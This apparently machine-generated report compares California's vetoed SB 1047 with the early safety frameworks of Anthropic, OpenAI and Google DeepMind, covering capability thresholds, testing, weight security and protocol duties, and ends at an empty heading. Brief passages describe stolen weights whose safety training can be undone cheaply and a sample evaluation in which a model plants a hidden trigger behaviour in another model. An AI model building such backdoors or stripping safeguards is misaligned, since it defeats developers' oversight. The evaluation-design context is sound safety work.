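# California's SB 1047 Compared with AI Developers' Own Safety Frameworks

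## The bill and the voluntary frameworks that existed beside it

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill would have required companies training these models to write and publish a plan for avoiding catastrophic harm, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they were following it.

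Several of the companies had already voluntarily written plans of this kind, under various names. These plans are generally called safety frameworks, and they are published policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Supporters of the bill pointed to this overlap. In *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the requirements "not onerous", partly because the risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers "already claim to implement". If that was right, the bill's practical effect was to require whatever the frameworks left out and to let someone other than the developer enforce the rest. The issue has continued since the bill failed, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*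 that new legislation increasingly treats the frameworks as a means of holding developers to account.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework ties a developer's precautions to what its models can do. Google DeepMind (2024) looked for the main ways a model could cause severe harm, and then for the minimum abilities a model would need to contribute to that harm. Those abilities mark a capability threshold, the point at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. For example, a model reaches one of the thresholds when it can significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats.

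Tests for dangerous abilities have to give a developer enough warning to prepare before those abilities fully arrive. Google DeepMind planned "early warning evaluations" that a model would pass before it reached the threshold. It aimed to repeat them with every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on additional data).

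When a model passes such a test, the developer strengthens its safeguards. Some protect the model weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, because a thief who copies them can run the model and remove the developer's built-in restraints. Others govern how the model is used, by training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring for misuse.

If the safeguards are not ready when the model is, the developer holds the model back, which is expensive. Google DeepMind pledged to put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests, so a pause was not its only option.

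### The frameworks in August 2024

Anthropic (2023), the maker of the Claude models, published the earliest of these documents on 19 September 2023 and called it a responsible scaling policy (RSP), the original term for any such framework. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Anthropic put its own Claude 2 at level 2 because it showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but was too unreliable to be of much use to an attacker. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or would show low-level autonomous capabilities. Anthropic had not yet defined level 4 but committed to doing so before it trained a level 3 model. Its central promise was to pause scaling or delay release whenever its ability to build more capable models exceeded its ability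 to follow the safety procedures for them.

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) three months later, on 18 December. It planned to grade its models low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. It would grade each model without safeguards, using versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question to see the worst case, and again with safeguards in place. Only a model graded medium or lower with safeguards could be released, and only one graded high or lower could be developed further. OpenAI's leadership would make these decisions. An internal Safety Advisory Group would make recommendations, but leadership could decide without it, and the board of directors could reverse leadership's decisions.

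Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, which set thresholds in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) called it exploratory in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* and hoped to have it fully implemented by early 2025. SB 1047 had already cleared its Senate committees when the framework came out, and the legislature held its final votes in August, months before Google DeepMind's target date.

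These three are the only detailed frameworks in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a survey from that August by a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. A footnote adds the AGI Readiness Policy of Magic, a start-up that had committed not to deploy frontier coding models until it had tested them for dangerous capabilities and put safeguards in place. The survey leaves out the AI Safety Framework that Naver, the South Korean internet company, had published on 17 June (NAVER, 2024). Naver's document fits the term less closely, and the later edition, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), includes it but does not count it among the frameworks with capability thresholds.

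Many more companies had promised to write a safety framework. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to voluntary commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with firms from Europe, the Middle East and Asia such as Mistral AI, G42, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each company to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to setting thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. Each company also undertook not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, but there is no penalty for breaking that promise. By December 2025 the number of signatories had grown to twenty, while METR counted twelve published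 frameworks, so at least eight signatories had not published one.

In August 2024, California's legislators had only the first versions of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks. All three companies have since rewritten them. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI has replaced its beta with version 2, and Google DeepMind reached version 3.0 in September 2025.

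### Which models and developers the bill covered

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 after circulating an outline in 2023. In California a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that promote it, and this one had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety had organised a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Industry associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed the bill.

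*Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), in the enrolled version that went to the governor, set its scope through three definitions. One of these, "covered model", meant a model whose training both used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer was to make a reasonable estimate of the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put the most advanced existing models at roughly a tenth of the computing threshold, and described the bill as aimed at models "not yet known to exist". The European Union's AI Act has a comparable threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations.

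From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could change the number of operations by regulation, but not the dollar figure, which would move only with inflation. Computing gets cheaper, and once 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, a model of that size would fall outside the law however dangerous it proved to be. The committee acknowledged that the legislature might then have to step in.

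Fine-tuning an existing covered model created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The term "covered model derivative" applied to unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, copies altered by means other than fine-tuning, and copies fine-tuned within the limit. The clause on fine-tuned copies is awkwardly drafted. Read literally, it covers only copies whose fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations but still cost more than $10 million, which would leave out ordinary, cheap fine-tuning. This is very unlikely to have been the aim, since the bill elsewhere required developers to test for the risks of later modification, including fine-tuning. The June version had no dollar figure in this clause.

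The bill defined a developer as the person or company that performed the initial training of a covered model or fine-tuned one past the limit. This definition decided who was responsible for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and change. A start-up that spent $2 million adapting such a model was not a developer and, as the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains, had no obligations under the bill. The company that had trained the original model had to take reasonable care (the ordinary negligence standard) to prevent derivatives from causing catastrophic harm.

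Under the bill, the original developer remained responsible for fine-tuning that used up to almost a third of the computing power needed for a model to qualify as a covered model. The committee was not sure that a developer could answer for that much fine-tuning. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments into which a model divides text. OpenAI said that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or one for every 65 million in the original training.

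### What the bill required

Most of the duties concerned critical harms, a defined term that covered, roughly, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain causes. The California Legislature required a developer to do the following:

- before training, protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated attackers;
- before training, build the capability for a full shutdown, which meant stopping the training of the model and all operation of the copies and derivatives the developer controlled;
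- before training, adopt a written safety and security protocol, the bill's counterpart to a safety framework, then publish it with limited redactions, carry it out as written and review it every year;
- before release, or any use beyond training and testing, assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them;
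- before release or such use, take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make the model's actions traceable to it;
- refrain from release or such use if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained;
- from 1 January 2026, hire a third-party auditor each year to check compliance, and publish a redacted report;
- send the state's Attorney General an annual statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior;
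- report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

Under the bill, the Attorney General could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or loss of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, a court could impose a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model just over the $100 million floor, the maximum penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million. The frameworks had no comparable penalties or outside enforcement. OpenAI's board could overrule its executives, but the company's framework gave no outsider that power.

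Other parts of the bill had less bearing on the frameworks. They required cloud providers to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, protected whistleblowers, and laid the groundwork for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

### From introduction to veto

The dates and votes below come from the legislative tracker FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

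| Date in 2024 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill in the Senate | |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
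| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate agrees to the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |
| 9 September | Bill goes to the governor | |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes the bill | |

The Senate first passed the bill on the day of the Seoul announcement, with one vote against. By late August there were nine votes against, even though legislators had softened the text. They amended it ten times, five of them after the first Senate vote. The most important changes came in August, after talks with industry. According to Tech Policy Press, legislators dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones. They also limited the Attorney General's ability to seek civil penalties from developers who broke a rule but had not yet caused harm, and lowered the standard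 developers had to meet from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care".

None of this persuaded Newsom. IAPP's *Last-minute legislative decisions shape California's AI, privacy regimes* reported his objection that the bill did not consider whether a system operates in a high-risk setting. Overriding his veto would have required two-thirds of each house, which in the Assembly meant 54 votes, six more than the bill had received.

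## How the 2023 outline and first draft borrowed from responsible scaling

SB 1047 grew out of SB 294, an outline of less than three pages that Wiener introduced on 13 September 2023. SB 294 was an intent bill, which California legislators use to publish a proposal and collect comments before they write the full text. TIME reported that Wiener had not yet decided how much computing power would bring a model under the bill, or which state agency would enforce it.

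### SB 294 and the Alignment Research Center

Wiener's office announced the outline in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. The outline would require AI companies to "practice responsible scaling" by testing their most advanced models for safety risks and telling the state how they planned to respond to any they found. The drafters had consulted the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, and the announcement included a statement of support from ARC's founder, Paul Christiano.

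ARC's evaluation team, ARC Evals, was the main promoter of responsible scaling. It became a separate organisation and in December 2023 took the name METR, under which it later published its surveys of safety frameworks. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) credits Christiano with much of the "intellectual content and design" of the idea. Christiano argued in his statement that companies could avoid most of the risk with "clear policies for looking for early warning signs of dangerous capabilities", and that California could hold them accountable by requiring such policies. The best-documented link between the legislation and the frameworks is therefore Christiano, who was the main designer of the RSP and publicly backed a bill to make something like it compulsory, on which his organisation had advised.

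SB 294 came out six days before Anthropic released its policy, and ARC Evals did not publish its general description until 26 September, so the drafters could not have copied a published policy. In a footnote, ARC Evals cited Wiener's press release as an existing discussion of responsible scaling. The outline and Anthropic's policy most likely had a common source. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), Anthropic described its commitments as "in the spirit of" the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for its advice.

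ARC Evals listed five components of a good RSP. Most of them have a counterpart in SB 294.

| Component of an RSP | Counterpart in SB 294 |
|---|---|
| Limits: which observations would show that further scaling is unsafe | Companies disclose when they would consider it dangerous to add unpredictable new capacities to a model |
| Protections: which current safeguards are necessary to contain catastrophic risks | Security measures to keep advanced models from foreign states |
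| Evaluation: how the developer will catch early warning signs | Companies disclose which risks they test for and how they plan to improve the tests |
| Response: whether the developer is prepared to pause if its protections fall behind | Companies disclose what actions and extra safety measures would follow warning signs |
| Accountability: how outsiders can verify and criticise what the developer does | A reviewing body assesses the disclosures and carries out further audits |

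SB 294 was closest to responsible scaling on testing and furthest from it on how developers should respond to the results. ARC Evals wanted developers to commit to pausing, whereas Wiener's office described only a duty to disclose what the company would do, so a company could apparently have complied by disclosing a weak plan. SB 294 was tougher in other respects, such as proposing legal liability for companies that failed to take appropriate precautions, which no company could impose on itself by publishing a policy.

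ARC Evals had a slower route to regulation in mind. It hoped that several developers would adopt RSPs, outsiders would compare and criticise them, and regulators would eventually draw on the practices that held up. It described RSPs as a first step for companies, not as a design for policymakers, and did not want them to replace regulation. It reworded that passage in October 2023, after some readers worried that it would seem to offer RSPs as a substitute. SB 294 appeared before any developer had adopted an RSP.

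### Federal sources

President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, between the outline and the full bill. It required companies developing very large models to report to the federal government on training, cybersecurity, who held the model weights and how the models performed in tests. SB 1047 used the order's threshold of 10^26 operations, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) confirms. Wiener told KQED that his bill drew heavily on the order.

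In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had made voluntary commitments at the White House to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to protect unreleased model weights. The committee also cited these commitments as evidence that the companies had already agreed to "similar safeguards". Because these commitments already covered testing and security, the bill's rules on both need not have come from responsible scaling.

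Responsible scaling had dropped out of the public case for the bill by then. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, Wiener's office cited the executive order, the developers' voluntary commitments and a new research consortium at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The office promised to write "industry-leading best practices" into law, but it did not use the phrase "responsible scaling" or quote ARC among the bill's supporters. ARC's documented role is in SB 294, and any further influence on SB 1047 has to be inferred from the bill's text.

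### Hazardous capabilities and the positive safety determination

The 7 February version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) relied on a concept close to the frameworks' capability thresholds. It defined a "hazardous capability" as a model's capability to enable a critical harm that would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. A capability counted even if outside experts had to modify the model to bring it out.

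Anthropic's level 3 rested on a similar comparison, with search engines and textbooks as the baseline. Under both texts, a developer could not excuse its model by arguing that a rival's was equally dangerous. Anthropic's baseline excluded other companies' language models, and the bill's excluded all covered models but not smaller models.

The bill used hazardous capabilities to decide which developers could escape most of its requirements. A developer made a "positive safety determination" if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The procedure went as follows:

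1. Before training, the developer determined whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities. It could do so by showing that the new model would score lower on all relevant benchmarks than a model already known to be safe.
2. If it could, it certified this to the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury.
3. If it could not, it had to secure the model, build a shutdown capability and adopt a safety and security protocol before it started training.
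4. After training, it tested the model and could make the determination then.
5. If it still could not, it had to put safeguards in place before release, and to hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remained.

This reversed the usual order of a safety framework. Anthropic's policy required stricter safeguards only once tests showed warning signs of level 3 capabilities. Under the bill, the developer of a model above the computing threshold had to meet the full set of duties until it could show that the model lacked the dangerous capabilities. The difference matters most when tests are inconclusive, because the developer would still have to meet all the bill's duties but would not yet need the stricter safeguards in Anthropic's policy.

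The February draft also would have brought the frameworks into law more directly. It required developers to implement all "covered guidance", which included the safety practices and testing procedures of "developers of comparable models". If Anthropic had voluntarily adopted a demanding test, a court might have held its competitors to it. Industry groups objected that nobody could tell what would qualify as a best practice. Wiener replied that the definition was deliberately open because the field was still changing, but the Senate Judiciary Committee found the language "arguably overly vague". The June amendments removed the term.

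### The safety margin

When a developer ruled out hazardous capabilities, it had to allow for "a reasonable margin for safety" and for later modifications to the model. Anthropic's policy made similar allowances for both but specified them in numbers.

Like Google DeepMind, Anthropic set its tests to trigger early. It aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the trigger and the dangerous level, and planned to test after every fourfold increase. A model that narrowly missed the trigger in one test could therefore use four times as much effective compute by the next and still be below the dangerous level by a factor of 1.5. This left some room for training to continue while the tests ran.

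To account for later modifications, Anthropic asked what a model could do after further work costing less than 1 percent of its total training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that would be less than $1 million of fine-tuning, added tools and better prompting.

The bill set no figure for the margin or for a limit on the cost of modifications. The margin only had to be reasonable, and the developer had to explain in its protocol how its tests allowed for one. The bill defined modification to include changes "by any means", such as further training, added tools and the removal of safeguards. This standard is much harder to meet than Anthropic's, since almost any model might become dangerous with enough additional training. By early June the legislature had added a partial limit, under which a model no longer counted as a derivative if its fine-tuning used more than 25 percent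 of the original computing power.

The drafters could have taken the safety margin from Anthropic's policy, which had been public for more than four months. But Wiener's office did not mention that policy when it announced the bill, and safety margins are common in engineering. The two provisions' shared purpose is therefore not enough to show that one came from the other.

### Certifying a model before it existed

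The first step of the procedure drew the most pointed objection. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that a developer had to train a model to test it, but could not start training until it had certified the model as safe. The coalition called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would prevent companies from training frontier models.

The Senate Judiciary Committee answered that the coalition had misread the bill. A developer had to determine *whether* it could make a positive safety determination, and if it could not, it could still train the model with the required protections in place. The committee expected most developers to take this route.

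The committee was right about the wording, but another clause did require developers to judge a model that did not yet exist. It barred them from beginning training if an unreasonable risk remained that someone, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. This was the closest the bill came to the commitment to pause training in developers' frameworks. The enrolled version has no equivalent, and its prohibition applies only to use and release.

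The exemption also required developers to predict hazardous capabilities, which was hard because these involve individual tasks. Wiener himself told the committee that a model's average performance rises predictably with computing power, but that its performance on any individual task is less predictable. Anthropic planned to forecast each model's capabilities before training, but only to inform its executives and board. It relied on tests during training to decide whether to continue. Under the bill, by contrast, a developer claiming the exemption had to certify such a forecast under oath. By April, a developer that made a good-faith error would remain in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

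On 16 April the Senate tried to settle the matter by changing the bill's wording. The California Legislature's amended text replaced the "positive safety determination" with a "limited duty exemption" and said that a developer "may", rather than "shall", determine whether its model qualified. The Chamber of Commerce made almost the same argument against the new version, although developers no longer had to make that determination.

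### The June amendments

In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption, the only provision that could have released a developer from most of the bill. It did so partly because it agreed with the Chamber that asking developers to assess a model "before it exists" was confusing. The committee also saw little sense in fully exempting some models above the computing threshold, since the bill was based on the premise that all such models were inherently risky. All developers of covered models would now need a governance programme and risk assessments.

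The committee also dropped the term "hazardous capability". The bill had previously used both "hazardous capability" and "critical harm", and had defined critical harm only by referring to the harms listed under hazardous capability. In the new version, the test throughout was whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. The committee presented the change as a simplification, and the February draft had already used unreasonable risk to decide whether a developer could train or release a model.

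The shift from testing for capabilities to testing for risk also moved the bill away from the developers' frameworks. Risk depends on a model's safeguards as well as its capabilities. Anthropic assessed capabilities and risk separately. To decide a model's level, it looked at underlying abilities and disregarded safety training, which it thought someone who stole the model could almost certainly undo for less than 1 percent of the training cost. Before release, experts would then try to extract dangerous help from the model with its safeguards on. The bill's enrolled text required a single testing procedure for unreasonable risk that "takes safeguards into account as appropriate". Developers still had to assess the effects of later modifications, but the clause no longer mentioned a safety margin and did not require developers to set a capability threshold.

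The committee also dropped the general comparison with a world without the model. It worried that the February wording would excuse a stabbing spree by an autonomous robot, since the robot's creator could just as easily have picked up a knife. Its replacement was a narrower exclusion for harms that resulted from publicly accessible information. The committee acknowledged that this did not account for information that another advanced AI had put online. The enrolled version closed most of that gap by counting only information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model or its derivatives. That brought the bill back towards Anthropic's rule that other companies' models should not count in the baseline.

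## The written safety and security protocol, clause by clause

Section 22603(a) of the final bill contains the duties that SB 1047 imposed before training. The California Legislature required the safety and security protocol to be "written and separate". It did not define "separate", but the natural reading is that the protocol had to be its own document, which need not have been the developer's existing framework. Today, under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic similarly uses other documents to address any legal requirements that go beyond the policy.

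The bill's definition of a protocol was undemanding. The document had to be used to manage risks throughout a model's life cycle, and it had to make compliance a condition of training, operating or possessing the model, or of giving outsiders access to it. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz joked that Meta could meet this definition with a document mocking safety, as long as Meta was required to follow it. Such a protocol would have failed section 22603(a), which listed nine required contents, lettered A to I.

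The table compares the protocol's contents and the related duties with the frameworks in force in August 2024: Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the beta version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. The companies have since replaced all three.

| Duty in the bill | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
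| Secure the model, including against sophisticated attackers | Opportunistic attackers at level 2; most non-state attackers, and partly states, at level 3 | Tighter security by the time a model reaches high risk | Five security levels, not yet matched to capabilities |
| A: protections that would amount to reasonable care | Set out for levels 2 and 3 | Set out by risk grade, partly as examples | Set out as options |
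| B: requirements that a third party can readily check | Several numbers and deadlines | A few | Mostly aims |
| C: a testing procedure for the model and its derivatives | Capability tests, then expert testing with safeguards on | Tests with and without safeguards | Early warning tests, still to be defined |
| D: how the tests allow for later modifications | Further work costing under 1 percent of training | Versions fine-tuned for misuse | "Reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning and added software |
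| E: use of the model to modify or create other models | Mostly left to level 4 | Part of the autonomy grades | Two thresholds for AI research |
| F and G: how the developer will meet the law and put safeguards in place | Safeguards only | Safeguards only | Response plan to follow once a model passes a warning test |
| H: conditions for a full shutdown | Conditions for a pause | Conditions for a pause | Conditions for a pause |
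| I: how the document may change | Board approval | Leadership decides; board can reverse | No procedure |
| Follow the document as written, with senior staff responsible | Responsible Scaling Officer | No compliance officer | No one named |
| Review it every year | "Periodically" | No fixed interval | "Periodically" |
| Publish it, with limited redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish material changes within 30 days | Changes recorded before they take effect | No deadline | "As appropriate" |

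### Protecting the weights

All three companies had promised to protect their model weights, but they reserved the strongest protection for models with dangerous capabilities. All of Anthropic's models were still at level 2 in October 2024. At that level, Anthropic promised to keep out opportunistic attackers, for example by limiting access to staff whose jobs required it. At level 3, it promised to make theft unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states. The level 3 promise excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, which Anthropic would consider at higher levels.

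OpenAI would tighten security by the time a model's risk without safeguards reached "high", and its own security team would judge whether the measures were sufficient. Google DeepMind described five levels of security. The lowest was ordinary corporate controls such as multi-factor authentication, and the highest allowed almost no human access to the weights. The company had not yet decided which level each capability would require.

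The bill's security duty began before training and did not depend on later test results. Developers had to guard against "advanced persistent threats", meaning adversaries with sophisticated expertise and significant resources, a description that fits the intelligence services of major states. The protections only had to be reasonable and appropriate to the risks, so a developer could still have argued that a weaker model needed less. The duty covered misuse and unsafe modification as well as theft.

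Anthropic makes a narrower commitment in its current policy. It commits to maintaining protections at least as strong as level 3 for models that could help a well-resourced team develop new biological or chemical weapons. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security that would hold off well-resourced attackers, but does not commit to doing so unconditionally on its own.

### Testing for what others might do with a model

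Items C, D and E dealt with testing. Anthropic and OpenAI already planned to test their models with and without safeguards, which roughly matched item C.

Each company also made some allowance for later modifications, which item D covered. OpenAI did so most directly, by planning to test versions fine-tuned for misuse. Google DeepMind did so in a single footnote sentence, which counted any capabilities that would result from reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and take actions). That sentence would probably not have satisfied item D, which required a detailed description of how the tests assessed such changes.

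The bill went further than the frameworks on copies outside the developer's control. Item C required the developer to test whether covered model derivatives, as well as the original, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. For an open-weight model, many of those derivatives would belong to third parties. Only Anthropic had a comparable rule. If it released the weights of a level 3 model, its expert testers would have to test modified versions too and find no practically important way to misuse them. Anthropic warned that such a test might be "difficult or impossible" to pass because fine-tuning can easily remove safeguards. The bill's test was less strict because it covered only unreasonable risk.

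Item E concerned models that could help someone modify a model or build a new one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind addressed much of this under AI research. OpenAI would grade a model "critical" if it could do the research entirely by itself, for example by finding and confirming a way to halve the computing power needed for training. Google DeepMind set one threshold at tripling the pace of algorithmic progress and a higher one at fully automating AI research.

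Anthropic mostly addressed the subject in its early ideas about level 4, but one of its five sample tests for level 3 was close to item E. In that test, the model had to fine-tune a small open-source language model to insult anyone who asked for its birthday but otherwise behave normally.

### Having the plan ready before training

SB 1047 would have required developers to include all nine items before training a covered model, so a developer that still had no testing procedure or planned safeguards could not lawfully have begun. The companies were still working out large parts of their own frameworks. Anthropic had yet to define its higher levels and described its approach as "building the airplane while flying it". Google DeepMind planned to write a response plan only after a model had passed its early warning tests.

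In July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that a training run could last several months, and that it was impractical to describe every pre-release test comprehensively and reproducibly before the run started. The legislature loosened the testing requirement in August. Under the enrolled text, the developer needed a testing procedure before training but could record the specific tests later, as long as it did so before release. It could also revise the procedure during training if it followed the amendment process that item I required it to describe.

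### Wording that an outsider could check

Item B would have changed the frameworks' language most. It required the protocol to state its requirements "in an objective manner" and in enough detail for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. The bill never took effect, so no court interpreted these words, but they can still be applied to a real commitment.

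In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to test its models for the next level's capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. This was among the most precise commitments in the three frameworks.

Anthropic's compliance with the three-month deadline is easy to check, because it takes only the dates of two successive rounds of tests. Anthropic has missed the deadline once. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reports that the company completed a set of evaluations three days late, and an extract on ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' policies, confirms that the missed deadline was the three-month one. The public learned of this only because Anthropic disclosed it, but an auditor under SB 1047 would have had access to the dates.

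The fourfold trigger is harder to check because effective compute has to be estimated. Anthropic defined it only "roughly" and planned to track it through measures such as the model's prediction errors on a test set. Suppose a new model used three times as much computing power as the last one tested. If better techniques added a further factor of 1.3, its effective compute was 3.9 times the earlier model's and no test was due, but with a factor of 1.4 it was 4.2 times and Anthropic should have tested. Two competent analysts could easily differ by that much. To satisfy item B, Anthropic would probably have had to specify the test set and the method of calculation.

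The policy's pass mark for its tests of autonomous capabilities was also ambiguous. The policy listed five tasks, such as building a simple worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) and tampering with a language model, and most had clear criteria for success. But the main text referred to a 50 percent "aggregate success rate", while the appendix counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries and set the pass mark at half the tasks. A model that completed every task exactly once in ten tries would score 10 percent by a literal reading of the main text and 100 percent by the appendix.

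Anthropic also called the five tasks placeholders and expected to change them substantially. It later used different ones, and acknowledged that the policy had been unclear about how and where to record the change. The new tests may well have been more accurate, as Anthropic believed, but an outsider with only the published policy could not have known which tests Anthropic was supposed to run.

The commitment as a whole would therefore probably have failed item B, although a page or two more detail could have fixed that. Even a clear rule could measure the wrong thing. *Responsible Scaling*, an assessment by the think tank IAPS, found the 50 percent threshold hard to relate to any level of risk to society.

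The other two frameworks were further from the standard. OpenAI would test whenever effective compute more than doubled, which raises the same measurement problem, and otherwise "as often as needed" to catch any non-trivial change. Its sample scorecard had X and Y in place of percentages. Mowshowitz welcomed the document in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, but called it very vague in several places and thought it depended on OpenAI honouring its spirit. Google DeepMind was only "aiming to" test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute, so it had not committed to doing so.

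Later versions have not moved steadily towards checkable wording. Anthropic now says it cannot specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. It still uses some numbers, such as a threshold set at a doubling of the rate of AI progress, with a worked definition of doubling. OpenAI's second version, as quoted by METR, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and people can reasonably disagree about what is sufficient.

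### Following the document as written

The bill would have required a developer to ensure that its protocol "is implemented as written", so missing a date in the protocol would have broken the law, whereas missing one in a voluntary framework risked embarrassment at most. The developer would also have had to designate senior personnel to ensure that employees and contractors complied, and to monitor and report on their compliance.

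Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was the nearest equivalent. The officer reported each quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board's members, and had to point out any shortcomings. The policy did not require the officer to be senior, but the company gave the post to co-founders, first Sam McCandlish and then, from October 2024, Jared Kaplan. OpenAI had its Preparedness team report monthly but made no individual responsible for compliance. Google DeepMind's first framework did not assign the job to anyone.

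A developer that must follow the protocol it writes has an incentive to promise less. Anthropic responded similarly without legal pressure when it completed evaluations late and concluded, among other lessons, that its policy needed more flexibility. The bill limited this response by excluding vague commitments in item B and weak ones in item A, which required the planned protections to be good enough to amount to reasonable care if they worked.

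The bill was also fairly lenient about small failures. A three-day delay would have been a violation, and an auditor who found it would have had to report it. But a harmless delay would not have triggered the penalties based on training costs, and the Attorney General could at most have asked a court for a remedy such as an order to comply.

### Changing the document

Item I required a developer to describe how it could amend its protocol but did not specify who had to approve amendments. Anthropic's board had to approve changes to its policy after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, a team proposing a change would submit the new text with evidence for and against it, and the proposal would go through the framework's usual decision process. Both procedures would probably have satisfied item I. Google DeepMind had no such procedure and said only that it would review the framework periodically.

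The bill required developers to review the whole protocol every year, taking account of changes in their models' capabilities and in industry best practices. A protocol could therefore have become outdated because competitors had improved theirs. None of the companies had committed to an annual review of its whole safety framework.

The bill gave a developer 30 days after a material change to its protocol to publish the new version and send it to the Attorney General. Anthropic's policy was stricter on this point because changes had to appear in the document before the company put them into practice. OpenAI did not commit to a deadline for publishing changes, and Google DeepMind said it would publish substantive revisions "as appropriate".

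Developers would also have had to keep a full copy of the protocol, with the dates of all revisions, for as long as the model was available and five years afterwards. Investigators could then have found out which version applied when a model was trained or released, even if the developer had since rewritten the protocol.

The bill did not prohibit a developer from weakening its protocol, as long as the weakened version still met item A. Anthropic's policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state were developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The company would have consulted government authorities first. It could have described this exception under item I, but the looser protocol would still have had to provide for reasonable care.

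### Publication and redactions

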